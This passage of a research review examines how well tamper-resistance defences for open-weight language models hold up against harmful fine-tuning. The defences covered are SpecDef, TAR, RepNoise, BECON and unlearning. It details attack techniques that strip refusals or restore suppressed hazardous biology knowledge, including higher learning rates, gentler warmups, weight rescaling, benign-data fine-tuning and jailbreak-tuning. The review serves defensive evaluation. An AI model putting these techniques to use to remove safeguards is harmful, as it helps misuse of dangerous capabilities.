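GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar threshold. LoRA training on harmful answers broke the undefended model in 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, the attack still raised the share of harmful answers to 67% at the lowest learning rate, in only 16 steps, although some runs diverged. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every run had diverged by the first check, after ten steps.

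Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, three optimizers that adjust their steps to the shape of the loss, did not get around the defence on Llama. Muon did best, but all its runs diverged once $\alpha$ reached 100,000. At $\alpha = 1{,}000$, Muon broke the model faster than it had without the defence.

The language-model tests all stopped when perplexity first doubled, so they don't show whether a model would have recovered with more training. The Stable Diffusion tests are better evidence on this because the attacks ran for 50 epochs. The researchers started from a version that had unlearned how to produce nudity and tried to restore the ability with LoRA. A detector then counted 311 instances of nudity in the test images. IMMA reduced this to 128, and SpecDef with a multiplier of 10,000 reduced it to zero. In a related attempt to restore Van Gogh's painting style, SpecDef at the highest multipliers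 left a model that produced only black images.

However, SpecDef had to cover most of the weights under attack. Getting the count to zero required changing at least 25 of the 48 matrices that connect the text description to the picture. Changing only one left 313 instances, no better than without a defence. Partial coverage can fail because of the chain rule. The paired layers compute the same function as before, so as long as they stay fixed, the gradient for every other weight is unchanged. In an October 2026 paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues make this point about output-preserving changes in general. SpecDef's protection therefore depends on the attacker training the weights that it changed.

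When SpecDef works, the inflated curvature makes training diverge on film reviews as readily as on harmful answers, so the method fails the trainability condition for immunization. Rosati and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest tying the enlarged singular values to particular kinds of data. They still see a use for the method in preventing the accidental loss of refusals, but it does this by preventing fine-tuning, and many people download open-weight models to fine-tune them.

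### The two limit theorems

SpecDef doesn't hide its change to the model, and Rosati and colleagues concede that an attacker might undo it by combining each enlarged layer with its partner. A defender could try to disguise the change, but the paper's limit theorems are meant to show that this wouldn't be enough.

They define a broad class of methods, called spectral reparameterizations, which raise the largest curvature above any level the defender chooses while leaving the model's outputs almost unchanged. The first theorem identifies how such a method has to work. It assumes that

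- the network alternates weight matrices with fixed activation functions,
- the inputs have limited length, and
- the activation functions and their first two derivatives do not stretch distances by much.

Under these assumptions, the defender can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, because the Hessian consists of sums and products of weights, inputs and activation-function derivatives, and the assumptions bound everything except the weights. With further technical conditions, the result extends to a transformer's attention and normalisation layers.

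The second theorem gives the price of reversing the change. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network of $n$ layers. An attacker who adds at most $(k-1)\,n$ linear layers can reduce the largest singular value to

$$M^{1/k}$$

without changing what the model computes. The added layers share the stretching that a single layer did before. If $M$ is a million, then $k = 2$ brings it down to 1,000, $k = 3$ to 100 and $k = 6$ to 10.

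The cost grows in proportion to $k$, and the $k$ that an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $M$. To get from $M$ down to a harmless level $m$, the attacker needs

$$k = \frac{\log M}{\log m}$$

If $m$ is 10, a defender who raises $M$ from a million to a trillion only doubles $k$, from 6 to 12. The defender can't stop an attacker by choosing ever larger multipliers, which would eventually exceed the precision with which computers store numbers.

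This is an upper limit on the effort an attack needs, so the theorem doesn't rule out an easier one. Rosati and colleagues think an easier attack is unlikely because simple rescaling and lower numerical precision both destroyed the defended model in their tests. The theorem also assumes an attacker who understands the defence and can change every weight.

### The measured cost

Rosati and colleagues first measured how many added layers were needed to restore learning in Llama-3.1-8B with a single defended layer. It took one added layer when the multiplier $\alpha$ was 100,000, two when it was a million, and three when it was a billion. In each case the model then passed 60% on the biology questions within 130 steps.

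Defending every layer made the attack need much more memory and time. The test used SmolLM2-360M, a small language model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of harmful fine-tuning. SpecDef enlarged the model from 360 to 876 million weights. Reversing the defense required about four times as many weights as the defended model when $\alpha$ was 100,000, six times as many when it was a million, and ten times as many when it was ten million. In one of these cases, the attacker's model had 4.99 billion weights, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

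For a model this small, the extra time is trivial, since ten steps of 7.5 seconds take little more than a minute. But if the same proportions held for a model with eight billion weights, the attacker would have to train one with nearly 80 billion, even at the mildest of the three settings. That could stop someone with a single graphics card, but not a well-funded group. Rosati and colleagues likewise conclude that such methods can deter attackers with little skill or money but offer no security against a state.

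### Which losses the theorems cover

Rosati and colleagues apply their conclusion to any open-weight method that tries to maximise the time harmful training takes. However, their theorems cover only methods that preserve the model's outputs and slow training by raising curvature without limit, and few resistance losses do both.

The condition-number methods are the closest match. Simple rescaling already defeats the linear version, so no new theorem is needed for it. BECON matches only in part, because its plateau term slows the attack in a different way.

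TAR, RepNoise and most unlearning methods seem to fall outside the theorems. Rosati and colleagues found that the weight matrices of models defended with these methods have singular values much like those of the undefended Llama model, with none above about 15, so an attack that reduces inflated singular values would have nothing to reduce. This doesn't make the methods safe, since varying the learning rate defeated all the earlier defences in the same paper.

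A theorem about restoring the speed of training doesn't settle whether a faster attack would still make the model collapse if it was trained with a self-destruction loss such as SEAM or CTRAP. The theorems also don't apply if the attacker can't access part of the model, as Huang and colleagues assume for Gradient Immunity.

A more general result from the October paper covers some of the gap. Rosati and colleagues consider any guarantee based on a property of the released model that output-preserving rescaling leaves unchanged, such as the information its features contain. The guarantee has to give the same minimum number of steps $B$ to every rescaled version of the model, so

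$$B \le \min_g\ \tau(\theta_g)$$

where $\theta_g$ ranges over the rescaled versions and $\tau$ is the hitting time. The guarantee can never exceed the number of steps needed from the fastest version. This does not show that a fast version always exists, and a defence would survive the argument if every version were slow.

Rescaling changes curvature, so curvature measured at release describes only the version the defender published. An attacker may be able to train a different version.

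### Flat or steep surroundings

SpecDef makes the loss around the released model as steep and curved as possible, while Vaccine, Booster and sharpness-aware unlearning are meant to make it flat. These approaches conflict less than they seem to, since Vaccine flattens the safety loss and Booster flattens the harmful loss.

Evidence that curvature makes earlier training fragile comes from *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, which looks at how quickly further training on ordinary text erases a narrow fine-tune. When the weights move by $d$, the fine-tuning loss changes by about

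$$\nabla L \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top H d$$

The second term is the part due to curvature. In experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, this term mattered more when the original fine-tuning data contained less ordinary text. If the same holds for safety training, a defender has good reason to want a flat safety loss. In principle, the harmful loss could be steep at the same time, but SpecDef doesn't produce this combination because it increases the curvature of every loss.

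The disagreement is about the harmful loss. Rosati and colleagues argue that flattening it is unlikely to work on its own, because low curvature lets the attacker use a higher learning rate. The attacker can also rescale the weights to turn a flat starting point into a steep one. In the model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, multiplying $v$ by 20 and dividing $u$ by 20 moves the start from $(0, 0.1)$ to $(0, 2)$ without changing the output $uv$. The attacker then needs one step instead of 29. Rescaling fails only at $(0, 0)$, which is exactly flat.

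They tested the idea on real defences by rescaling 20 layers of each defended model with a multiplier of only 10. A RepNoise model that had reached 46% on the biology questions after 510 steps passed 60% in about 26 steps after rescaling. For an unlearned RMU model, the number of steps needed fell from more than 510 to 23. TAR resisted better, averaging 51% when the runs stopped, though at least one run diverged.

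Rosati and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier defences rely on local flatness. On the runs where RepNoise resisted the attack, its gradients did become small while the loss stopped changing. But the same rescaling also sped up the attack on the undefended model, from 100 steps to 20, so part of the effect is faster training. Several defended models also had larger gradients than usual at the start of the attack, which doesn't fit the idea that they were released on a plateau.

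Combining the two approaches can weaken the defense. Against harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, RepNoise alone kept the share of harmful answers at 10% after about 2,600 steps. Adding SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000 raised the share to 70% after 40 steps, and no runs diverged. With a multiplier of 100,000, every run diverged. SpecDef combined better with TAR, and then needed lower multipliers to cause divergence.

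Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile flat and steep losses by seeking both a plateau and a large condition number. The plateau makes gradients small, and high curvature in one direction can stop the attacker from compensating with a larger learning rate. They prove a lower bound on the harmful loss after a given number of steps, which a defender needs and the two classical results do not provide. The bound is a shrinking fraction of the starting loss minus a term that grows with the learning rate and with the squared length of the gradient at each step. However, the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and requires small gradients along the whole path of the attack, while the defender can shape the gradients only around the released model.

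The experiments show the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues trained a BECON-defended Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone, using LoRA. After five epochs, 1% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with 13% for RepNoise and 43% for TAR. By 20 epochs BECON's rate had risen to 27%, above RepNoise's 16%, and by 100 epochs all three were between 52% and 56%. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect to training for longer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

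## What happened when others repeated, varied and prolonged the attacks

BECON's inventors discovered its weakness because they kept their own attack running for 100 epochs. Most of the evidence for resistance losses comes from their inventors, who also chose the attacks, the settings and the stopping point. Few of them tested their method as hard as BECON's inventors did. Other researchers have usually found less resistance. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier review, write that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the most that outside testers have found is several hundred.

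### Running the same attacks again

In their 2024 study of durability, Qi and colleagues chose to re-examine RepNoise and TAR because both papers state clearly which attackers the defence is meant to stop and what would count as failure. They tested the models that the defences' developers had released, mostly with attacks that the papers claim the defences can withstand.

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with the original code, data, training settings and harmfulness classifier. The original code fed the examples to the model in a fixed order, so an attack gave the same result every time. They turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, and they could reproduce the published scores by turning shuffling off. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five attacked models was almost as harmful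 as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

The published scores were therefore real, but they came from lucky runs. The RepNoise paper had already reported that the method depends on the random seed of the defender's training, so chance affects both the defender's training and the attacker's retraining. After the model is released, only the attacker can keep trying.

The reruns on TAR gave a similar result. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five runs of each attack exceeded 60%. The released TAR model starts near 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 70%. The fault in TAR's test code had hidden the variation between runs by repeating data orders from the defender's own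 training.

In the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found the same inconsistency. A model trained with TAR resisted attacks better than one without safeguards, whether the attacker trained all the weights or only a small added part. But the same attack could succeed or fail depending on the random initialisation. Zhang calls this a critical security risk, because one success is enough to produce a model that people can misuse.

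### A spike in the first steps

To see why some attacks on TAR failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at every step. In the attacks that tended to fail, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients caused updates so large that they broke the model. This may also be why the order of the data matters so much, since the first few batches determine the size and direction of those updates.

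If this explanation is right, an attacker who starts more gently should succeed. Qi and colleagues tried a version of one published attack with a gentler start and a gradual slowdown later. The early spike largely disappeared, as the explanation predicts. The loss fell smoothly to near zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the biology score. The two versions differed in more than the start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gentler start.

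Qi and colleagues' results suggest that some of TAR's protection came from unstable training rather than from the intended mechanism, in which the model keeps the attacker's loss high by spreading its predictions evenly over all possible words. People who train neural networks often run into instability and have standard ways to deal with it, so an attacker might get past this part of the defence without knowing it exists.

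The results also depended on the training software. Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training programs with a widely used one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and kept the model, data and main settings the same. Attacks on RepNoise then succeeded more consistently and left the model as harmful as an undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable. The programs differ in small details, such as which parts of the text count towards the loss, and a defender can't control which program an attacker uses.

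Some attacks didn't need harmful data. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. These examples were atypical, since one set changed the model's persona and tone and the other came from earlier research on which harmless examples damage safety most. With TAR, fine-tuning on the defender's own retain set recovered most of the WMDP biology score. The defender had used those texts to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and they weren't supposed to contain the missing knowledge.

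### Asking the same questions differently

Part of TAR's apparent safety disappeared without further training. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and checks which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format. The model then tended to answer in free text instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human readers work out which option each answer meant.

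The first released version of the TAR biology model scored above 45% under this test, compared with about 25% under the standard one. The undefended model scores about 70%, so the defended model had kept at least two-fifths of the knowledge it appeared to have lost.

Tamirisa and colleagues separately found a fault that probably explains this. Their retain set contained many biology texts, so the training had been preserving some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. They removed the texts and released a second version, whose score no longer jumped in the chat format, but which often gave garbled answers to harmless questions about biology. Qi and colleagues used the second version for their fine-tuning tests, so this fault did not cause the failures under fine-tuning.

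### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the first version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They reported 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long. After the exchange with Qi and colleagues, whom they thank in the later version, they reduced the claim to hundreds of steps. They now report 26 attacks on the biology model, with a default of 500 steps and three repeats of each attack with different seeds.

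The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after the attacks. The change in the averages gives a rough idea of how much the original tests overstated how well the defences worked.

| Defence | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| LLMU | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |

RMU and LLMU had the same accuracy before the attacks in both versions, so the later attacks must have been more effective. TAR's figures are harder to compare because the model itself had changed. TAR still had an advantage over the other two methods after the correction, but the claim about how long it lasts was no longer supported.

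Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is weak against LoRA and that its resistance varies at some learning rates that differ from those in the simulated attacks. They expect that future work could easily fix both problems.

### Five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues tested how the learning rate affected ten earlier defences in their February 2026 paper, which also introduced SpecDef. They counted how many steps each model needed to exceed 60% on WMDP's biology questions, averaged over three runs with different seeds, and stopped a run after about 510 steps if the model had not reached that score. The table gives the counts for some of the models at four of the five learning rates, or the final accuracy where a model did not reach 60%.

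| Model | Accuracy before attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached (56%) | 40 steps | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | 33% | Not reached (47%) | 40 steps | 30 steps | 33 steps |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | 28% | Not reached (46%) | 73 steps | 43 steps | 63 steps |
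| TAR | 29% | Not reached (31%) | 126 steps | 66 steps | 66 steps |

All four defences in the table failed within 130 steps at five times the lowest rate. A researcher who tested only the lowest rate would have thought that they all worked. TAR would have looked almost perfect, because its accuracy rose by only two percentage points after 510 steps.

The models started from different accuracies, which makes the delays hard to interpret. The undefended model had to gain 12 points to reach 60%, while the RMU model had to gain 34. Rosati and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the models defended with earlier methods all reached the target eventually. That is a good answer to the question of whether the defences fail. But some of the delay may reflect the greater distance to the target, so the table probably overstates how much the defences slow learning.

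TAR and RMU are easier to compare, since they start only three points apart. At the three higher rates in the table, the attack took 2.2 to 3.2 times as many steps on TAR as on RMU. TAR's nested loop therefore seems to slow the attack, but by fewer than 90 steps.

These counts are also well below the hundreds of steps in the revised TAR paper, but the two tests are not strictly comparable. Rosati and colleagues trained on WMDP questions, while most of TAR's own test attacks used biology texts, which are a less direct way to raise a WMDP score.

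Results also varied by chance between runs. For GradDiff, an unlearning method that raises the loss on dangerous texts and keeps it low on ordinary ones, the reported average at a learning rate of 0.000005 is 223 steps, with a standard deviation of 248. Two runs of about 80 steps and one that hit the 510-step limit would give these figures. If so, an attacker would probably have succeeded in about 80 steps on the first or second attempt, and the defence was weaker than the average suggests.

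The slowest model to learn in the comparison came from the Deep Ignorance project, whose developers had filtered dangerous texts out of its original training data. It did not reach 60% within the step limit at a learning rate of 0.00001, and took 126 steps to get there at 0.00003.

Rosati and colleagues also varied the optimizer, and report that optimizers that adjust to the curvature of the loss very easily undid the earlier defences. In their tests on image generation, LoRA fine-tuning took at most ten epochs to restore Van Gogh's painting style to a model protected with IMMA.

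### A search for the worst settings

Raising the learning rate made the attacks stronger in that comparison, while a gentler start made them stronger against TAR in the earlier one. No single setting is strongest against every defence, so a tester who tries only one can easily miss an attack that works.

TamperBench deals with this by searching. It ran 40 trials for each combination of 21 models and nine attacks, about 7,500 in total, and counted only results within the limit on lost ability. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless examples, and one disturbs the model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights.

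Every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74, and for undefended models with seven or eight billion weights it was between 0.86 and 0.90. For 14 of the 21 models, the strongest attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the kind of prompts people use to get around refusals. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on harmful examples and 0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, so an attacker would gain little from jailbreak-tuning.

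#### Models with defences

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other research groups had trained to be harder to misuse and had released. Only two did noticeably better than the original under any of the attacks. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model had already lost much of its general ability before the attacks. CRL, which trains a model to separate its features of harmful text from those of ordinary text, had a worst-case score of 0.87 and an average of 0.85 over the malicious attacks, the same average as the original.

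Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves, including Booster, T-Vaccine, SDD and TAR, and applied each to three models. The results were no better:

- Booster, SDD, CRL and a method called RSN-Tune changed the average malicious score by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no effect on the other two models.
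- T-Vaccine and a method called CTRL damaged the Llama models so badly that they scored only 7–9% on the general knowledge test, down from 38–46%. Even so, their average malicious score was at least 0.70.

The last result is odd because most questions on that test have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A model that weak may not be able to give an attacker correct instructions, even if it scores well on StrongREJECT, which measures how specific and convincing its answers sound. Some of the lost points may also be due to the model not answering in the required format. This accounted for eight percentage points of the drop with the released TAR model.

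Hossain and colleagues took the settings for each defence from the original papers, even for models that those papers never used, which may have made the defences look weaker than they are. To check this, they also searched over the defender's settings for Booster and a version of TAR. Tuning helped against their weakened attack, which was short and used little harmful data, though not always by much. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, tuned Booster lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.41, a much smaller improvement than on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuned TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the damage to the model's ability in five of six cases. Both tuned and untuned versions remained largely ineffective against the full-strength LoRA attack.

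Small improvements in these scores should be treated with some caution, because models without any special defence differ by similar amounts. The version of Qwen3-4B that had received ordinary post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant) averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the raw model. That difference is larger than the one TAR produced, although the post-training was not designed to resist fine-tuning. In the Llama-3 family, however, post-trained models usually ended up more harmful than raw ones. Hossain and colleagues looked at sample answers and concluded that these post-trained models refused about as often as the raw ones but gave better answers to harmful requests.

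TamperBench mainly tests refusals, so it doesn't directly test whether TAR keeps dangerous knowledge out of reach, which is TAR's main purpose. TAR's inventors had found it much less effective at protecting refusals. The capability limit also relies on a sample of only 560 questions from one test. When scores on that sample fell by at least a tenth, scores on four other ability tests did too in 79–89% of cases, so the sample is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how much an attack has reduced the model's abilities.

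#### Harmless fine-tuning

The two attacks with harmless data raised harmfulness much less than the malicious ones did, and caused little loss of ability. Harmfulness averaged 0.35 across these two attacks for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL lowered this to 0.26, the clearest benefit that any of the five released defences showed against harmless fine-tuning.

The search kept the most harmful of 40 trials, and no ordinary user would choose settings that way. These figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the damage that a careless or unlucky user might do with those datasets than to the typical damage. Estimating the typical damage would require averaging over settings that people actually use, which nobody in this comparison did.

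### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of the attack. They took the idea from research on inputs that fool classifiers, where the standard advice is to double the number of attack steps and check whether the attacker's success still rises. If it does, the original test was too short to be good evidence about the defence.

They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails for three epochs (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points during each run, they measured the StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new harmful prompts and the model's average accuracy on 600 questions from four general tests. They attacked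 the undefended models in the same way.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference after three epochs. The six defended models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

The results for ability are less uniform. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

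| Defence and model | Final harmfulness | Ability at release | Final ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA, Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

The Vaccine model became both more harmful and more capable during the attack. CTRAP is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin a model, but in this run the attack lowered the model's capability by only about seven percentage points, so the attacker still got a model that was harmful and fairly capable.

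VAA on Qwen3 comes closer to the collapse that a self-destruction method aims for, even though VAA is meant to preserve refusals. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363, then fell to 0.241 as the model's ability dropped to about the level of guessing. An attacker could have stopped earlier and probably would have.

VAA on Zephyr is the exception to the general pattern. Its harmfulness rose slightly but never exceeded 0.069 at any checkpoint or learning rate. However, VAA had already cut Zephyr's ability by more than a third, from 66.4%, before the attack began. VAA did not give the same protection on the other three models. Without further tests, it is hard to tell whether this version of Zephyr learned to refuse durably or simply became harder to train on anything.

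#### What the extra steps add

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning, but their curves suggest that the delay is often short. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, after about as much training data as it did in the undefended model. One epoch over the same data would therefore usually have been enough to reveal the failures.

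In the first epoch, every step brings new examples, so the length of training and the variety of data increase together. The attacker repeats examples only in the second and third epochs, and most of the rise came before then. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the defences failed because the attack was long or because it used far more harmful examples than many of the original tests. Fan and colleagues' results for sharpness-aware unlearning suggest that variety matters, because new texts restored more knowledge than repeated ones.

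Several other limits affect how much weight the individual results can bear:

- Each run used a single seed, so the result for one defence on one model could be unusually good or bad.
- The researchers used the same 600 questions to choose the settings for four of the defences and to measure ability later.
- They adapted sharpness-aware unlearning, which its inventors had designed to remove biology knowledge, so that it would protect refusals. Its poor results don't count directly against the original use.
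- None of the six defences uses the information-removal template, so the tests say nothing about how RepNoise holds up in longer attacks.

Chance could easily explain one bad run, but it is unlikely to explain 72 rises out of 72. The limits matter more for comparisons between defences. They also apply to the one good result, VAA on Zephyr. That attack stopped after three epochs, so Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether the defence would survive a longer one.

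### What each kind of test can show

A successful attack proves that someone can break a particular released model. One run is enough for this, and Qi and colleagues' reruns are convincing for that reason, even though they cover only two defences. A failed attack proves much less. Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ each time, and a tester runs it $n$ times without success. The chance of seeing this is $(1 - p)^n$. To rule out a given $p$ with 95% confidence, the tester needs

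$$(1 - p)^n \le 0.05$$

Five failures in a row rule out only success rates above 45%. An attack that works one time in three could still fail all five times. Ruling out success rates above 10% would take 29 failures in a row, and no test described here repeats an attack nearly that many times.

Varying the learning rate can show that a good result depends on one narrow choice, as it did for RMU, RepNoise and TAR. Counting the steps to a fixed threshold also roughly measures the delay, if the models start from similar scores. But a fixed list of learning rates covers just one of the attacker's choices. A search such as TamperBench's covers many more and comes closest to what a determined attacker would do. Its result is still a lower limit on the worst case, because a longer search or a better attack could find something more harmful. The result is also a maximum, so it shows little about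 how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

Measuring the model throughout a long attack shows when the protection fails and how much the attack has damaged the model by then. This is the best way to test a self-destruction method, because an attacker can stop at any point. However, a run with one seed and fixed settings tests only one possible attack.

Most of these tests used ordinary fine-tuning that was not designed for the defence being tested. Zloczower and colleagues chose such an attack so that nobody could attribute the failures to a specially designed method. The main exceptions are the gentler attack on TAR, which Qi and colleagues designed after studying how the defence worked, and the rescaling attack that Rosati and colleagues derived from their own theory. Qi and colleagues argue that any claim of security should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are built for the particular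 defence. An adaptive attack is unnecessary if a defence has already failed an ordinary one, but it is the obvious next test for a defence that has passed, as VAA on Zephyr did.

None of the four large comparisons includes SEAM, LoX or AntiDote, so the evidence that these methods resist fine-tuning still comes mainly from their inventors. Even a model that resisted every kind of fine-tuning could be vulnerable to other manipulation, such as the training-free attacks that *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports.

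Developers have rarely published tests like these before releasing a model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. For the others, any public tests came only after the weights were released, when the developer could no longer act on the results.

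## Knowledge that is suppressed and knowledge that is absent

The Deep Ignorance model had no resistance term, but it withstood the range of learning rates that Rosati and colleagues tried better than models with any other defence except SpecDef. Its training data had been filtered, so an attacker had to teach it dangerous biology. The other models had learned the subject before anyone tried to protect them. A resistance term usually makes such knowledge harder to reach but leaves it in the weights, so the attacker only has to restore access.

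### Recovering facts that the attacker doesn't have

The number of steps an attack needs can't distinguish suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge, because a model may score well after a short attack either by remembering or by learning quickly. Deeb and Roger (2024) address this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They unlearn a set of unrelated facts and split them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The attacker fine-tunes the model on $T$ and then tests it on $V$. The facts in $T$ don't help anyone guess those in $V$, so any knowledge of $V$ that returns must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

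Their definition of removal follows the same idea. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The answer is gone if the mutual information between the two is zero:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

This means the weights would look the same, apart from random variation, if the true answer had been the other year. An attacker who doesn't know the answer would still have to guess after any number of training steps on unrelated facts.

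Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B and three kinds of facts from its original training: the years of historical events, general knowledge, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. In each case, the attacker trained on 628 facts and took a test on 157 others. Deeb and Roger compared three unlearning methods, including RMU and GradDiff, using the recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

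The rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The rate is slightly higher than the share of knowledge that came back, because guessing alone gives a rate well above zero. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is four-fifths as far above guessing as the original score. Retraining still brought back most of the historical dates even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material they wanted to keep fell to 25%.

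As a control, they invented names and birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays, so a model learns very little from the test that it doesn't already know. They then taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning before unlearning them. Recovery rates fell below 35% for two of the three methods, which suggests that knowledge from a recent fine-tune is easier to remove. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just added may overestimate how well it works.

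In a harder test, they made sure the knowledge was still present. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them while still giving others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

RepNoise, which is meant to remove information, also failed the test. After a long search over learning rates and training lengths, Deeb and Roger recovered as much information from the RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

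A successful recovery is strong evidence that a model had kept the knowledge, but a failed one doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, learning to reveal some facts might not reveal the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on one task helps with another.

Later work on unlearning supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares six methods and concludes that they tend either to leave the targeted knowledge recoverable by emphasizing the right keywords, or to destroy much else along with it.

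### Filtering the original training data

In the surest form of absence, the model never sees the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter has up to two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, which settles the matter for more than 90% of them.
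2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and decides which ones contain dangerous biology.

The strongest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and discarded about 5% of that data. Filtering had no visible effect on the models' general abilities.

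Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology test, so the test is an imperfect measure of what a model knows about biology. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

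The attacks trained the models for two epochs on the WMDP collection of biology papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, at a learning rate of 0.00002. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted the attacks substantially throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over defences added after training.

An attack with harmless data shows the difference between suppression and absence more directly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. They did the same to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model's activations on dangerous texts to point at right angles to their original direction. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Siddiqui and colleagues had seen the same pattern in image classifiers.

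#### What filtering did not prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. An attacker with a search tool could exploit this, although they could also read the search results without the model's help.

An attacker who already has the right texts can still teach a model the knowledge it lacks. How long this takes depends on the attacker's data and training settings as well as on what knowledge is missing.

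O'Brien and colleagues also tried to fill the gap with false information by adding documents that contained deliberate errors about biology to the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

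#### Later attacks at other learning rates

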